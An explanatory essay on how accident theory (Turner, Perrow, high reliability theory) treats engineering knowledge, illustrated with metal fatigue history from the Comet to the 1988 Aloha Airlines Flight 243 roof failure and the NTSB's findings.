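# Epistemic accidents: how the limits of engineering knowledge revise normal accident theory

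## Accident theory before epistemic accidents: warnings, interactions and component failures

Researchers who study technological disasters have long asked whether a well-run technology can fail without anyone having made an avoidable mistake. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer argued that it can, because engineers can have good reasons to believe something false about their machine. Downer called a disaster that begins this way an epistemic accident. The main example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988.

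Downer was correcting existing theory. Most researchers before 2010 looked for warnings that people had missed in the years before a disaster. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, broke with that approach in 1984 by arguing that certain disasters come from small failures that combine in ways nobody could have predicted. He called these disasters normal accidents, or system accidents. By "normal" he meant inevitable, though such accidents may be very rare.

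### Disasters with warnings

Until the late 1970s, almost everyone who studied technological disasters was an engineer. Investigators blamed accidents on faulty machines or careless operators, and IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* points out that neither cause seemed relevant to sociology.

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, changed this by reading public inquiry reports. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the inquiries into three major disasters. His 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, drew on 84 such reports, according to a review of the book, *The Failure of Foresight* (2022).

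*Barry Turner*, a 2023 retrospective, describes Turner's theory that a disaster begins years before anyone notices it. An organisation starts with beliefs about the hazards it faces and takes precautions to match. Events that don't fit those beliefs then accumulate, overlooked or misread, during what Turner called the incubation period, until a trigger exposes the gap in the defences. Damage follows, then rescue, then an inquiry, after which everyone revises their beliefs. People miss the signs because a visible problem distracts them from a larger one, they dismiss complaints from outsiders, their safety rules are out of date, or they would rather not think about the worst. Turner called the result a failure of foresight because people could in principle have had, and heeded, the information that would have prevented the disaster.

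Aberfan was one of Turner's cases, as his widow recalled in Management Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*. On 21 October 1966, a heap of colliery waste 500 feet above this Welsh village started to slide towards the schools below (McLean, 2009, *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*). It killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Nobody had needed new science to see the danger. The tribunal of inquiry devoted almost 100 pages to earlier slides of the same kind, including one in December 1939 about five miles away, according to the American Geophysical Union's blog site (AGU, 2016).

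Turner warned against judging decision-makers harshly in hindsight, and he wrote of "limits on our ability to reduce uncertainty" and to prevent disaster. Downer reads this as a concession that organisations often cannot, in practice, use the warnings that exist, but Turner's wording is broader. Still, by Downer's account, Turner found warnings in every disaster he studied, and later researchers built on that finding rather than on his caveat.

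In the mid-1980s, a group at Berkeley asked instead why some organisations run dangerous technology for years with so few disasters. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied American air traffic control, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. Their high reliability theory holds that such organisations share technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. La Porte and Paula Consolini also credited these organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) objected in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*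 that most high-technology systems do not allow such knowledge.

Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger explained how experts can stop recognizing a warning as a warning. Engineers found damage to the booster seals on flight after flight, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and they came to accept the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

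### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before 1979, when the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident asked for his help. He set out the argument in the 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* and at full length in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

Perrow starts from the observation that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail at times. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which handle a single failure well. But two or more failures, perhaps small ones, can interact in a way that no designer anticipated, defeating the backups and confusing the operators. Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to this.

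Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. *When accidents are normal* quotes the book's definition, which concerns parts that interact "outside the normal production sequence". In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gives the example of a chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem in one place can appear somewhere unexpected. An assembly line, by contrast, is a linear system because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

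A tightly coupled system has little slack. One event quickly causes the next, the order of steps is fixed, and substitutes are hard to find. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because people can understand a failure as it happens but can't stop it.

Perrow put the two properties on the axes of a grid and placed whole industries on it. A few of his placements:

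| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

System accidents belong to the top right-hand cell. Perrow argued that better training and more safety devices will reduce the number of accidents there but cannot eliminate them, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems whose failure could kill hundreds at once. (Downer moves the assembly line to the tightly coupled row because one stoppage halts the whole line, but his argument does not depend on this change.) The placements are rough. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues reproduce a footnote in which Perrow conceded that he may have inferred some placements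 from how often an industry seemed to have system accidents, which would make the scheme partly circular.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit carried heat out of the reactor core under high pressure. Water in the secondary circuit took up that heat and turned to steam, which drove the turbine. The sequence on 28 March 1979 ran as follows, according to Perrow's article and a course summary of his book, *Normal Accidents*:

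1. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The leak probably caused a false signal, and two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped. The turbine shut down, and heat stopped leaving the core.
2. Emergency pumps started, as they should have. But maintenance staff had closed the valves on their pipes two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that could have revealed this, and eight minutes passed before anyone found out.
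3. The reactor shut itself down, which ends the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to let some of it off. The valve should then have closed. It stuck open.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. In fact the light registered only that a signal had gone to the valve. Cooling water escaped for 140 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of it.
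5. High-pressure pumps began forcing fresh water in. The operators saw the level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that cushions the circuit against shocks and must not fill up completely. They cut the pumps back, as their training required. No instrument measured the water level in the core, which was falling.

The first four failures took thirteen seconds. Coupling made them worse because the steam generators in this manufacturer's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in rival designs. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest to a newcomer to the control room, about two hours into the accident.

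Perrow argued that any one of the four failures would have been easy to handle alone. Three of them had happened before. But "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand", as he put it, and the operators could not handle all four together.

In his short retelling, Downer mistakenly writes that the relief valve "should have opened but did not". In Perrow's account, the problem was that the valve opened and stayed open.

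Downer's more important simplification is to present a normal accident as a coincidence of trivial errors, billions to one against, which nothing marks out beforehand and which will hardly ever happen the same way twice. Perrow's article describes earlier warnings, and he wrote that Three Mile Island seemed "almost a simulation of two previous accidents at other plants". The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. One failure was in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators cut back the pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators would do eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was at about nine per cent of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with the same equipment. His superiors took up the proposal, but it stalled in the customer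 service division. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also predicted much of what was going to happen and sent his analysis to the regulator and the manufacturer.

That sounds like a textbook failure of foresight. Perrow denied it. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and he thought that only hindsight could separate the signal from the noise. Experts at the manufacturer disagreed about whether cutting back the pumps was even a mistake. An operator who knew the right instruction would still have had to recognise which kind of accident he was in. (The manufacturer did send out new instructions afterwards. They proved dangerous at another plant within months, and had to change again.)

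These are good points, but they show only that acting on the warning was hard. Several engineers identified it in advance. Perrow's own evidence therefore makes his claim that such warnings exist only in retrospect too strong for this case, and Three Mile Island is a less pure example than Downer's use of it requires. The general argument does not depend on this example, because a system with enough parts will sooner or later produce a combination that nobody has warned about.

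### Accidents that good practice should prevent

Perrow held that system accidents are far less common than component failure accidents, in which one part fails and brings down others along paths that the designers expected. The failure of a dam is one example, and Downer gives another, an electrical surge that damages an aircraft's wiring. The classification depends on whether the designers had anticipated the interaction, as Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains, and not on the size of the disaster.

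In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow writes that component failure accidents "could be prevented". He puts Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill outside the class of true system accidents and calls them all "clearly avoidable". He gives three reasons why such accidents keep happening: managers press for production; investigators with interests to protect blame the operators and not the design; and insurers who can make more money from investing premiums than from promoting safety let the public bear the losses. None of these reasons involves an engineer who tested properly and got the wrong answer.

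Perrow was more guarded in the 1981 article. He called accidents with a single, limited failure "discrete" and said they can be prevented "to the extent that accidents ever can." He separated these from "unique" accidents, such as the collapse of a building in a giant earthquake, against which no reasonable precaution exists. He also remarked that complex systems presumably contain many unknown risks, which nobody can calculate. This comes close to Downer's argument, but Perrow made the remark while discussing how owners avoid liability, and he did not develop it. The later division between system accidents and component failures has no place for it.

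Although Perrow, when asked about Turner's work, replied that there was "not much in common" between them, both treated accidents that do not arise from unforeseeable interactions as preventable in principle through proper testing, thorough inspection and good management. Turner and his successors applied this view to accidents in general, while Perrow applied it to all but system accidents, which by his own reckoning were a minority.

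Downer objects that the premise assumes a view of engineering knowledge that its users had not argued for. On this view, a careful engineer can find out how a part will fail, so a false belief must be somebody's lapse. Production pressure can explain why an airline skips an inspection, but not why an inspection schedule that everybody followed and had good reason to trust was wrong. Metal fatigue is a fair test of the premise. An aircraft fuselage that cracks open is a single structure failing from a known cause, which makes it a very clear component failure in Perrow's sense, and by 1988 engineers had been studying such cracks for decades.

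## What aircraft engineers believed about metal fatigue, 1954 to 1987

Metal fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads that it could easily withstand individually. Each load does a little permanent damage. At first the damage is atomic in scale, and the part keeps its full strength. Then a crack forms, usually where stress concentrates, such as at a scratch or the edge of a rivet hole. Each further load lengthens the crack, and a longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip, so it grows faster until the remaining metal breaks suddenly. Inspectors can do little during the early stage. Downer quotes an engineer who said that until cracking begins, nobody can tell "whether it will begin in 20 years, or tomorrow".

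Most iron-based metals have a fatigue limit, a stress below which they do not fatigue. The aluminium alloys in aircraft skins have no clear limit, and engineers think they fatigue at any stress. Designers who use aluminium therefore cannot prevent fatigue by keeping the stress low. They have to estimate how many times a part can be loaded before it cracks, and how many more times before it breaks.

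In a fuselage, the load that matters most is the pressure of the cabin air. In a thin cylinder, the stress around the circumference equals the pressure difference times the radius, divided by the thickness of the skin. Hashmi, in *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243*, puts the greatest pressure difference in an early Boeing 737 at 7.5 pounds per square inch and the thickness of its skin at 0.036 inches. With a radius of about 74 inches, that gives

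7.5 × 74 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 15,400 pounds per square inch,

or very roughly a quarter of what would break a sound sheet of the usual alloy. (The estimate ignores the stiffeners, which take some of the load.) The stress along the length of the cylinder is half as large, which is why pressure cracks tend to run lengthwise.

The skin takes this load once per flight, whether the flight lasts twenty minutes or ten hours, so engineers count each flight as one cycle. The number of cycles affects cracking in a pressurized fuselage far more than the hours in the air do, according to *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the 1988 accident.

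### The Comet and its misleading test

The British de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in service. On 10 January 1954, a Comet of the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) broke up after leaving Rome for London and fell into the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board. BOAC grounded its Comets, modified them to address every cause anyone could suggest, and resumed flights on 23 March. On 8 April, another Comet, flown by South African Airways from Rome to Cairo, broke up while climbing to 35,000 feet, killing all 21 people on board. Nobody recovered that wreck, so investigators inferred the cause from the crash's similarity to the other losses.

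In 1953 De Havilland's engineers tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue by repeatedly pressurizing a section of fuselage, which lasted about 18,000 cycles. According to the British court of inquiry that reported in 1955, the Comet lost in January 1954 had made 1,290 pressurized flights, and the one lost that April had made 900. The test section had therefore survived about 14 times as many cycles as the first aircraft and 20 times as many as the second.

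After the April loss, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough put a whole Comet into a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised and depressurised its cabin. Water hardly compresses, so a burst in the tank would not destroy the evidence. The cabin failed after 3,057 cycles, including 1,221 flights in service.

The inquiry explained why de Havilland's section had lasted so much longer. Before the fatigue test, engineers had used the same section to test the cabin's strength, raising the pressure to about twice the working level. At the corners of openings, where the stress was highest, the metal stretched permanently, while the metal around it stretched only elastically. When the engineers let the pressure off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the corners. Each later cycle had to overcome this compression before it could pull a corner apart, so it did less damage than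 it would have done to a Comet in service, which had never been put under such a pressure.

Some of the gap may have been ordinary scatter, since identical parts can crack at very different times. But the fatigue test gave the wrong result because of the overpressure test, which was itself good practice.

The inquiry placed the first break in the January accident in the Comet's roof, at an opening for a radio direction-finding aerial, not at a passenger window. In the tank test, the cracks ran from an escape hatch on the left side, according to *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010). Downer repeats the popular account, in which the Comet's square windows concentrated stress at their corners and airliners have had oval ones ever since. The passenger windows were squarish with rounded corners. The popular account is right that stress gathers at the corners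 of openings, but it omits why a crack at one corner destroyed the whole aircraft. Tiffany and his colleagues write that the skin was highly stressed and not very tough, and that the structure had no straps, or frames fixed directly to the skin, that could stop a running crack.

### Safe life, fail-safe design and damage tolerance

Engineers could respond to metal fatigue in two ways. In the older approach, safe-life design, they estimate how many cycles a part will last, divide by a safety factor, and retire the part when it reaches that number of cycles. The Comet showed how badly this can fail if the estimate is wrong.

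Fail-safe design depends less on that estimate. The designer accepts that a part may break and arranges for the rest of the structure to carry the load until somebody finds the damage. One way is to place several members side by side, so that the others can carry the load if one fails. Another, which suits a pressurized skin, is to add strips of metal that stop a crack before it grows too long. According to Tiffany and colleagues, Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed decided on fail-safe design in the early 1950s, before the Comet accidents. After 1954 it became the aim of the whole industry.

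American and British rules allowed a manufacturer to choose either approach, and neither country specifically required a fatigue test. If a structure could survive the failure of any one part, it seemed to matter less when that part would fail, and a manufacturer could certify the structure without finding out.

On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, when its right horizontal stabilizer, half of the small wing at the tail, came off. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board. According to the British findings in the National Academies Press' *Excerpts From Official Accident Reports*, a fatigue crack had been growing for about 7,200 flights in the top member of the stabilizer's rear spar, its main beam. Boeing had designed the spar so that the other members would hold if this one broke. They held, but not long enough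 for the inspections then in force to find the break.

Each step in the design of the stabilizer was sensible. An earlier version of the 707 had a smaller stabilizer, whose spar had cracked in a test only after the equivalent of about 240,000 flights. Boeing enlarged the stabilizer, saw that the old spar would no longer be fail-safe, and designed a new one with an extra member. Flight tests then showed that the stabilizer twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its aluminium skin with stainless steel. Engineers checked that this had not reduced the structure's strength, but they did not realise that the stiffer skin put more load on the fasteners in the spar and greatly shortened its fatigue life. They also had not allowed for the way the stabilizer shook on every landing when the pilots raised the speed brakes. Boeing never ran a fatigue test on the new stabilizer, and the rules did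 not require one.

The investigators called the spar design "evidence of a responsible approach" but faulted its assessment, certification and inspection. When airlines checked the 521 aircraft with the same stabilizer, they found cracks in 38.

The next step was damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that the structure already contains a crack. They use fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow, to calculate how far the crack will extend with each flight and the length at which the structure could no longer carry its loads. Inspections must be frequent enough to catch the crack after it becomes detectable and before it reaches that length. The US Air Force had been moving toward this approach since 1969, when an F-111 crashed after only 105 flying hours because of a flaw in a forged part. In 1978, the year after Lusaka, the FAA added damage tolerance to its rules for new airliners.

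For types already in service, manufacturers had to draw up supplemental inspection programmes on the same principle. The one for the 737 was due by November 1985. Boeing included only parts whose cracks would otherwise go unnoticed. It left out the thin fuselage skin because its engineers expected a serious crack there to open a hole and let out the cabin air, which would make the damage noticeable. The programme's term for such damage was "obvious". Other manufacturers did include fuselage skin in their programmes, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1989) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. A competent engineer in 1985 could therefore have chosen differently, but Boeing's choice followed from a belief about the 737 that the company had tested at length.

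### The 737 fuselage and the tests behind it

The 737's skin was thinner than that of earlier Boeing jets because the aircraft was shorter and flew with less pressure in its cabin. Boeing glued a second layer of aluminium, cut into a waffle pattern, to the inside of the skin. The ribs of the waffle included tear straps, which were bands running around the fuselage every 10 inches.

The straps were meant to control cracks. When a lengthwise crack reached a strap, the extra metal would turn it so that it ran around the fuselage instead. The skin would then peel open in a flap and let air escape, lowering the pressure and reducing the force driving the crack. Engineers called this flapping, or controlled decompression.

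Large sheets of skin met at lap joints, where the upper sheet overlapped the lower by about three inches. On the first 291 aircraft, Boeing bonded the overlap with an adhesive that cured at room temperature and added three rows of rivets. The rivets had flush heads, and the recesses for the heads went through the full thickness of the thin outer sheet, leaving a sharp edge at the bottom of each hole. A sharp edge is a bad place to put stress, but the adhesive was meant to carry the pressure load, and with a sound bond the rivets would carry little of it.

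Boeing tested several parts of this design. According to Hashmi, it tested the bonded joints in small samples and in a full-scale panel and found no problems. Its engineers believed that production workers would make bonds as good as those in the tests.

For the tear straps, Boeing built a curved panel like the roof of a Quonset hut, put it under pressure, and drove two blades through the skin, one on either side of a frame. Maclin, in *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, gives Boeing's own account of these tests. One development panel failed completely, but others held cracks 40 inches long or opened safely in flaps, and Boeing settled on a design that it considered able to tolerate damage of that size. (Maclin gives the width of each blade as 12 inches, and Downer gives 15.)

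Forty inches is the length of two bays, the spaces between neighbouring frames, which were 20 inches apart. Downer wrongly describes it as two of the 10-inch panels between tear straps, which would total only 20 inches. He says Boeing based the limit on its estimate of the damage from a broken engine blade flying through the fuselage, which it expected to cause the worst rupture. The blade tests imitated such an event fairly well. They rested on the belief that a long crack would appear suddenly, from an outside cause, in otherwise sound skin.

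Boeing tested half a section of 737 fuselage for fatigue by pressurizing it 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the aircraft's design life. The section developed no major cracks. This again went beyond the rules, since the FAA did not require full-scale fatigue testing. Engineers believed that pressure cycles were what wore out a fuselage, so a new section in a dry laboratory could stand in for an aircraft after decades of use. Any test can differ from real use in ways that matter, and here the difference was in the bonds. The NTSB thought the section had probably escaped cracking because its bonds were good to begin with.

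Neither these tests nor certification covered multiple site damage, in which small fatigue cracks form at many neighbouring rivet holes. Boeing did have some evidence from full-scale fatigue tests of the 707, during which cracks formed at many fasteners in adjacent bays. The cracks grew until they joined up within one bay, and then the skin flapped open and the air escaped safely. Maclin writes that Boeing relied on this result, but that as aircraft aged in the 1980s, its engineers were uncertain what would happen if the cracking were worse than in the 707 test.

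The belief in flapping rested on blade tests, a fatigue test of a related aircraft and, as the FAA notes, the record of aircraft in service. This was respectable support, but nobody had tested a 737 lap joint with a failed bond and a long row of cracked holes. Boeing did so only after the 1988 accident, in which many small cracks joined into a long one. When its engineers cut small simulated cracks into the lap joints of 737 panels, the panels broke apart instead of flapping.

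According to Downer, engineers also believed that cracks at rivet holes could not grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between one inspection and the next. If so, inspectors would have a chance to find the damage before the tear straps were needed.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew by 1987

The belief that the bonds would hold was the first to prove wrong. The adhesive came on a cloth tape that workers had to keep on dry ice until shortly before use. If the tape was too cold, water condensed on it, and if it warmed too early, it began to cure before the joint was closed. Some joints came out weak and some areas never bonded, in no predictable pattern. Moisture got into the gaps and corroded the metal, and the corrosion forced the sheets further apart.

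Airlines first reported corrosion in the lap joints in 1970. In May of that year Boeing issued a service bulletin, a notice of recommended work, telling airlines how to seal the joints, but sealing helped only partly.

In 1972 Boeing stopped using the process. From the 292nd aircraft onwards, it made the joints thicker and let the rivets carry the load. For the aircraft already built, it issued Service Bulletin 737-53-1039 in July 1972, which called for the lap joints to be inspected for corrosion.

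Reports emerged in 1974 that tear straps were also separating from the skin. The *Boeing 737 Fuselage Structural Integrity Program* (1989) describes the bonded inner layer as both carrying load and stopping tears, so a bad bond could help start a crack and also disable the part meant to stop it. Boeing revised the bulletin that year to add inspections for fatigue cracks, and warned that long use of an aircraft with separated joints would produce them. No airline had yet reported one. The warning was correct and came ten years early, but the FAA did not make the inspections compulsory.

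In 1984, Aloha Airlines was the first to report a fatigue crack in a separated lap joint. In April 1987, a foreign airline reported several more. Boeing told the FAA and, on 20 August 1987, revised the bulletin for the third time, giving it "alert" status and asking airlines to inspect all the lap joints.

In October 1987 Boeing found multiple site cracking in the rear fuselage of a 737 that it was testing for fatigue. Maclin describes what appears to be the same test. The fuselage came from a retired aircraft that had made 59,000 flights, and its bonds were mostly sound. Boeing kept pressurizing it until the cracks joined and spread across two bays, and the skin flapped open safely. Boeing calculated from the rate of growth that an airline flying 3,000 times a year would have 12 years between the first detectable crack and the joining of cracks. Data from an aircraft in service whose joint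 had separated completely cut this to six years, which Maclin still considered ample. The test confirmed that multiple site damage occurred in the 737, but it also further supported the belief that such damage would grow slowly and end safely.

At about the same time the FAA issued Airworthiness Directive 87-21-08. Unlike a service bulletin, a directive is compulsory. It required airlines to check lap joints with eddy currents, an electrical method that can find cracks too small to see. Hashmi gives the deadline as 30,000 landings, or within the next 250 for aircraft already near or past that figure. But the FAA did not adopt the whole of Boeing's bulletin. Engineers name each lap joint after the stringer, or lengthwise stiffener, that it follows, numbering down from the top of the fuselage on each side. The FAA's account of the coverage comes to this:

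| Lap joint | Fatigue cracks reported in service by 1987 | Boeing's 1987 bulletin | FAA directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-4 | Left and right | Covered | Required |
| S-10 | Right | Covered | Not required |
| S-14 | Right | Covered | Not required |
| S-19, S-20 and S-24 | None listed | Covered | Not required |

An FAA employee later testified that the agency chose S-4 because its statistics showed that joint was the most likely to crack, and because it had considered how much work the inspections would involve.

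## The Aloha accident of 1988: what failed and what investigators concluded

In April 1988, the left S-10 joint (S-10L) failed on a Boeing 737-200 that Aloha Airlines flew on short trips between the Hawaiian islands. Boeing's 1987 bulletin covered that joint, but the FAA's directive did not.

The aircraft was 19 years old. It was the 152nd 737 that Boeing built, and one of the 291 with bonded lap joints. It had flown for 35,496 hours, well short of its design life of 51,000, but it had made 89,680 flights, more than the 75,000 Boeing had designed it for. The average flight lasted about 24 minutes. On many of these flights the cabin never reached full pressure, so it went through fewer full pressure cycles than flights. Only one 737 had made more flights, and Aloha also owned it.

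### The flight of 28 April

The first officer walked around the aircraft before dawn and saw nothing unusual. The crew then flew three round trips between islands without inspecting the outside again. According to the FAA, the airline did not require them to. While boarding Flight 243 at Hilo, a passenger noticed a lengthwise crack in the skin near the door, along the upper row of rivets at S-10L. She did not mention it to the crew.

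The flight left for Honolulu at 13:25. At 13:46, as it levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin's skin and structure above the floor tore away, starting just behind the front door. The rush of air swept out Clarabelle Lansing, a flight attendant standing at row 5. The captain took over from the first officer and descended quickly towards Maui. The left engine stopped on the way, but the aircraft landed thirteen minutes after the roof came off.

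The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* lists 89 passengers and 6 crew on board. Lansing was the only person killed. Seven passengers and another flight attendant were seriously injured. Some other accounts give 90 passengers and 5 crew because they count an air traffic controller riding in the cockpit as a passenger.

The damage also extended below the floor. The Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Jetliner’s Damage Greater Than Suspected* reported that seven floor members and a control cable had broken. NTSB member Joseph Nall said, "Few aircraft with damage that extensive have ever landed safely."

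### How small cracks took off the roof

The part of the fuselage where the break began fell into the sea, and searchers never found it. The NTSB therefore had to infer where the break started. It used the crack that the passenger had seen, the damage to the rest of the aircraft and to Aloha's other 737s, the growth rate of surviving cracks, and the history of the lap joint. It concluded that the failure most probably began at S-10L near body station 440. (Body stations are positions along the fuselage, in inches from a point near the nose.)

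Put together, the NTSB's findings and the FAA's account give this sequence:

1. The poor adhesive bond gave way as moisture corroded the joint.
2. The rivets took over the pressure load.
3. Stress concentrated at the sharp edges of the rivet holes. The holes were alike and carried similar loads, so cracks started at many of them.
4. Each flight lengthened the cracks a little.
5. The metal between neighbouring cracks gave way, and the cracks joined into one long crack.
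6. The tear straps did not turn this crack aside. Either the straps had separated from the skin, or there was too much cracking in the joint, or both. The skin tore away instead of opening in a flap.

The fifth step is the dangerous one because it is sudden. A simple calculation with made-up dimensions shows why it is sudden. Suppose rivet holes 0.2 inches wide are spaced 1 inch apart, center to center, which leaves a strip of metal 0.8 inches wide between neighboring holes. Suppose also that the pressure puts a stress of 15,000 pounds per square inch on sound skin, about the figure for the 737, and that the metal breaks at 60,000. Each strip carries the load from 1 inch of skin, so its stress is 15,000 divided by its width in inches. If a strip breaks, assume the strips on either side each take half its load, so each now carries one and a half times as much as before.

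Now let a crack a quarter of an inch long grow from both sides of a hole:

| | Narrowest strip (inches) | Stress in that strip (pounds per square inch) | Stress in such a strip after its neighbour breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cracks | 0.80 | 19,000 | 28,000 |
| One hole cracked | 0.55 | 27,000 | 41,000 |
| Every hole cracked | 0.30 | 50,000 | 75,000 |

With one cracked hole, the row could carry more than twice its normal load before any strip broke. Even if a weakened strip broke, its neighbours would hold and the damage would not spread.

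With cracks at every hole, the row still holds, though with a margin of only 20 per cent. An inspector looking at any single hole would see the same two quarter-inch cracks as before. But if one strip breaks, the stress in the next rises to 75,000, so it breaks too and overloads the one after it, and the row comes apart like a zip. (The calculation leaves out the extra stress at the tips of the cracks, which makes things worse, and the stiffeners, which help.)

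This also explains why the tear straps were less effective than the blade tests had suggested. In those tests, the metal beyond the strap was sound, whereas in a joint with multiple site damage, there is a row of weakened holes beyond the strap. The FAA calls cracking "widespread fatigue damage" when it is so extensive that the structure can no longer carry the loads its designers must allow for.

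### What the NTSB found at Aloha

In November 1987, Aloha's inspectors checked the S-4 joints as the FAA's directive required, saw cracks on the right-hand side and repaired them in two places. After the accident, laboratory staff found many more cracks in the same joint.

Investigators could work out how long some of these cracks had been in November, because a growing fatigue crack leaves fine lines, called striations, on the broken surface. In a letter to the airline, the NTSB (1989) reported that five of the largest cracks were between 0.110 and 0.154 inches long after the accident and had grown by less than 0.02 inches in the 2,624 flights since the inspection, so they must have been about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long in November. Aloha's inspectors checked the aircraft again after the accident and reliably found any crack longer than 0.08 inches with their eddy-current equipment. Maintenance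 staff said they had also used it in November, but the records contained no mention of this. The NTSB concluded that the staff had either not done the eddy-current inspection or done it too poorly to find the cracks.

This is strong evidence that Aloha inspected badly, but even a perfect inspection of the joint at S-4 would not have checked S-10L, the joint that failed. The case against the airline over S-10L is that it had previously found a 7.5-inch crack there on another of its 737s and had Boeing's bulletin. The NTSB considered that this should have led Aloha to set up a programme to find and repair the damage.

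The airline's general maintenance programme had a flaw that was easy to miss. Boeing recommended a D check, the most thorough inspection of the structure, every 20,000 flying hours. Aloha did one every 15,000 hours, which looks stricter. But Boeing had assumed one and a half flights per hour, and Aloha's aircraft made about three:

- Boeing's schedule: 20,000 × 1.5 = 30,000 flights between checks
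- Aloha's schedule: 15,000 × 3 = 45,000 flights between checks

Fatigue in a fuselage depends on the number of flights, so Aloha was waiting 50% longer between D checks than it should have. It also spread each check over eight years, in 52 separate pieces of work, much of it done overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next morning. As a result, nobody examined the whole structure at once. The FAA had approved these arrangements.

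The inspections were hard to do well. The directive called for a close look at about 1,300 rivets and, if an inspector found a defect, an eddy-current check of about 360 more in that panel. Inspectors worked at night on scaffolding or on top of the fuselage, sometimes tied to the hangar rafters by ropes. The NTSB pointed out that after hundreds of sound rivets, people start to expect the next one to be sound too. The inspector who found the S-4 cracks had received two hours of formal training in these methods from a Boeing representative. Aloha's planners had put the directive and the bulletin in the inspectors' mailbox without comment. Experts at the NTSB's public hearing later disagreed about what the documents required.

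After the accident, investigators found signs of corrosion along the lap joints of almost every Aloha 737, such as bulging skin, popped rivets or flaking paint, and the airline sold two more of the aircraft for scrap. The NTSB thought that pilots and maintenance staff had come to regard such signs as normal. Corrosion probably also caused the left engine to fail. When the roof came off, the floor bent and pulled on that engine's control cables, which snapped because rust had thinned them. Boeing had recommended stainless steel cables in 1977, after Aloha itself reported a corroded one, but the accident aircraft still had the original kind.

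In November 1987, months before the accident, Boeing evaluated Aloha's maintenance at the airline's request. It found that Aloha's most heavily used 737s were in poor structural condition and that the airline needed a structures engineer immediately. According to the FAA, its inspector for Aloha was denied access to these findings. The inspector was also responsible for nine other operators and seven repair stations around the Pacific. An FAA team visited Aloha in December but concentrated on manuals and records, and reported nothing about structural maintenance.

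### The verdict and the dissent

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the separated bonds and the fatigue damage. It listed these contributing factors:

- Aloha's management did not supervise its maintenance staff properly.
- The FAA did not evaluate Aloha's maintenance programme properly or pick up the weaknesses in its inspections and quality control.
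- The FAA did not require inspection of all the lap joints in Boeing's bulletin.
- After the early trouble with the bonds, Boeing did not produce a complete permanent repair and the FAA did not require one.

The NTSB was cautious about the third of these, writing that the likelihood of the accident "may have been reduced" if the FAA had required a full inspection.

One of the NTSB's five members dissented, agreeing that undetected fatigue cracking caused the accident but objecting to singling out Aloha's maintenance, arguing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the accident. All five agreed on the recommendations that the NTSB sent to the FAA in July 1989.

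### The fluid hammer hypothesis

Matt Austin, a boiler engineer, had flown on the same aircraft a week before the accident. He came to believe that the NTSB had missed a step. Gary Stoller described Austin's hypothesis in USA Today in January 2001.

Austin thought the fail-safe design had worked at first, and a hole about 10 inches square had opened in the roof near body station 500. In his account, the escaping air then carried Lansing into the hole, and her body blocked it for an instant. Stopping fast-moving air so abruptly would cause a brief, very high local pressure, called a fluid hammer, and Austin argued that this tore the fuselage apart. His main evidence was a mark on the outside of the aircraft, which he took to be the imprint of her head. He accepted that fatigue cracks had weakened the skin, and disagreed with the NTSB only about how the hole led to the loss of 18 feet of roof.

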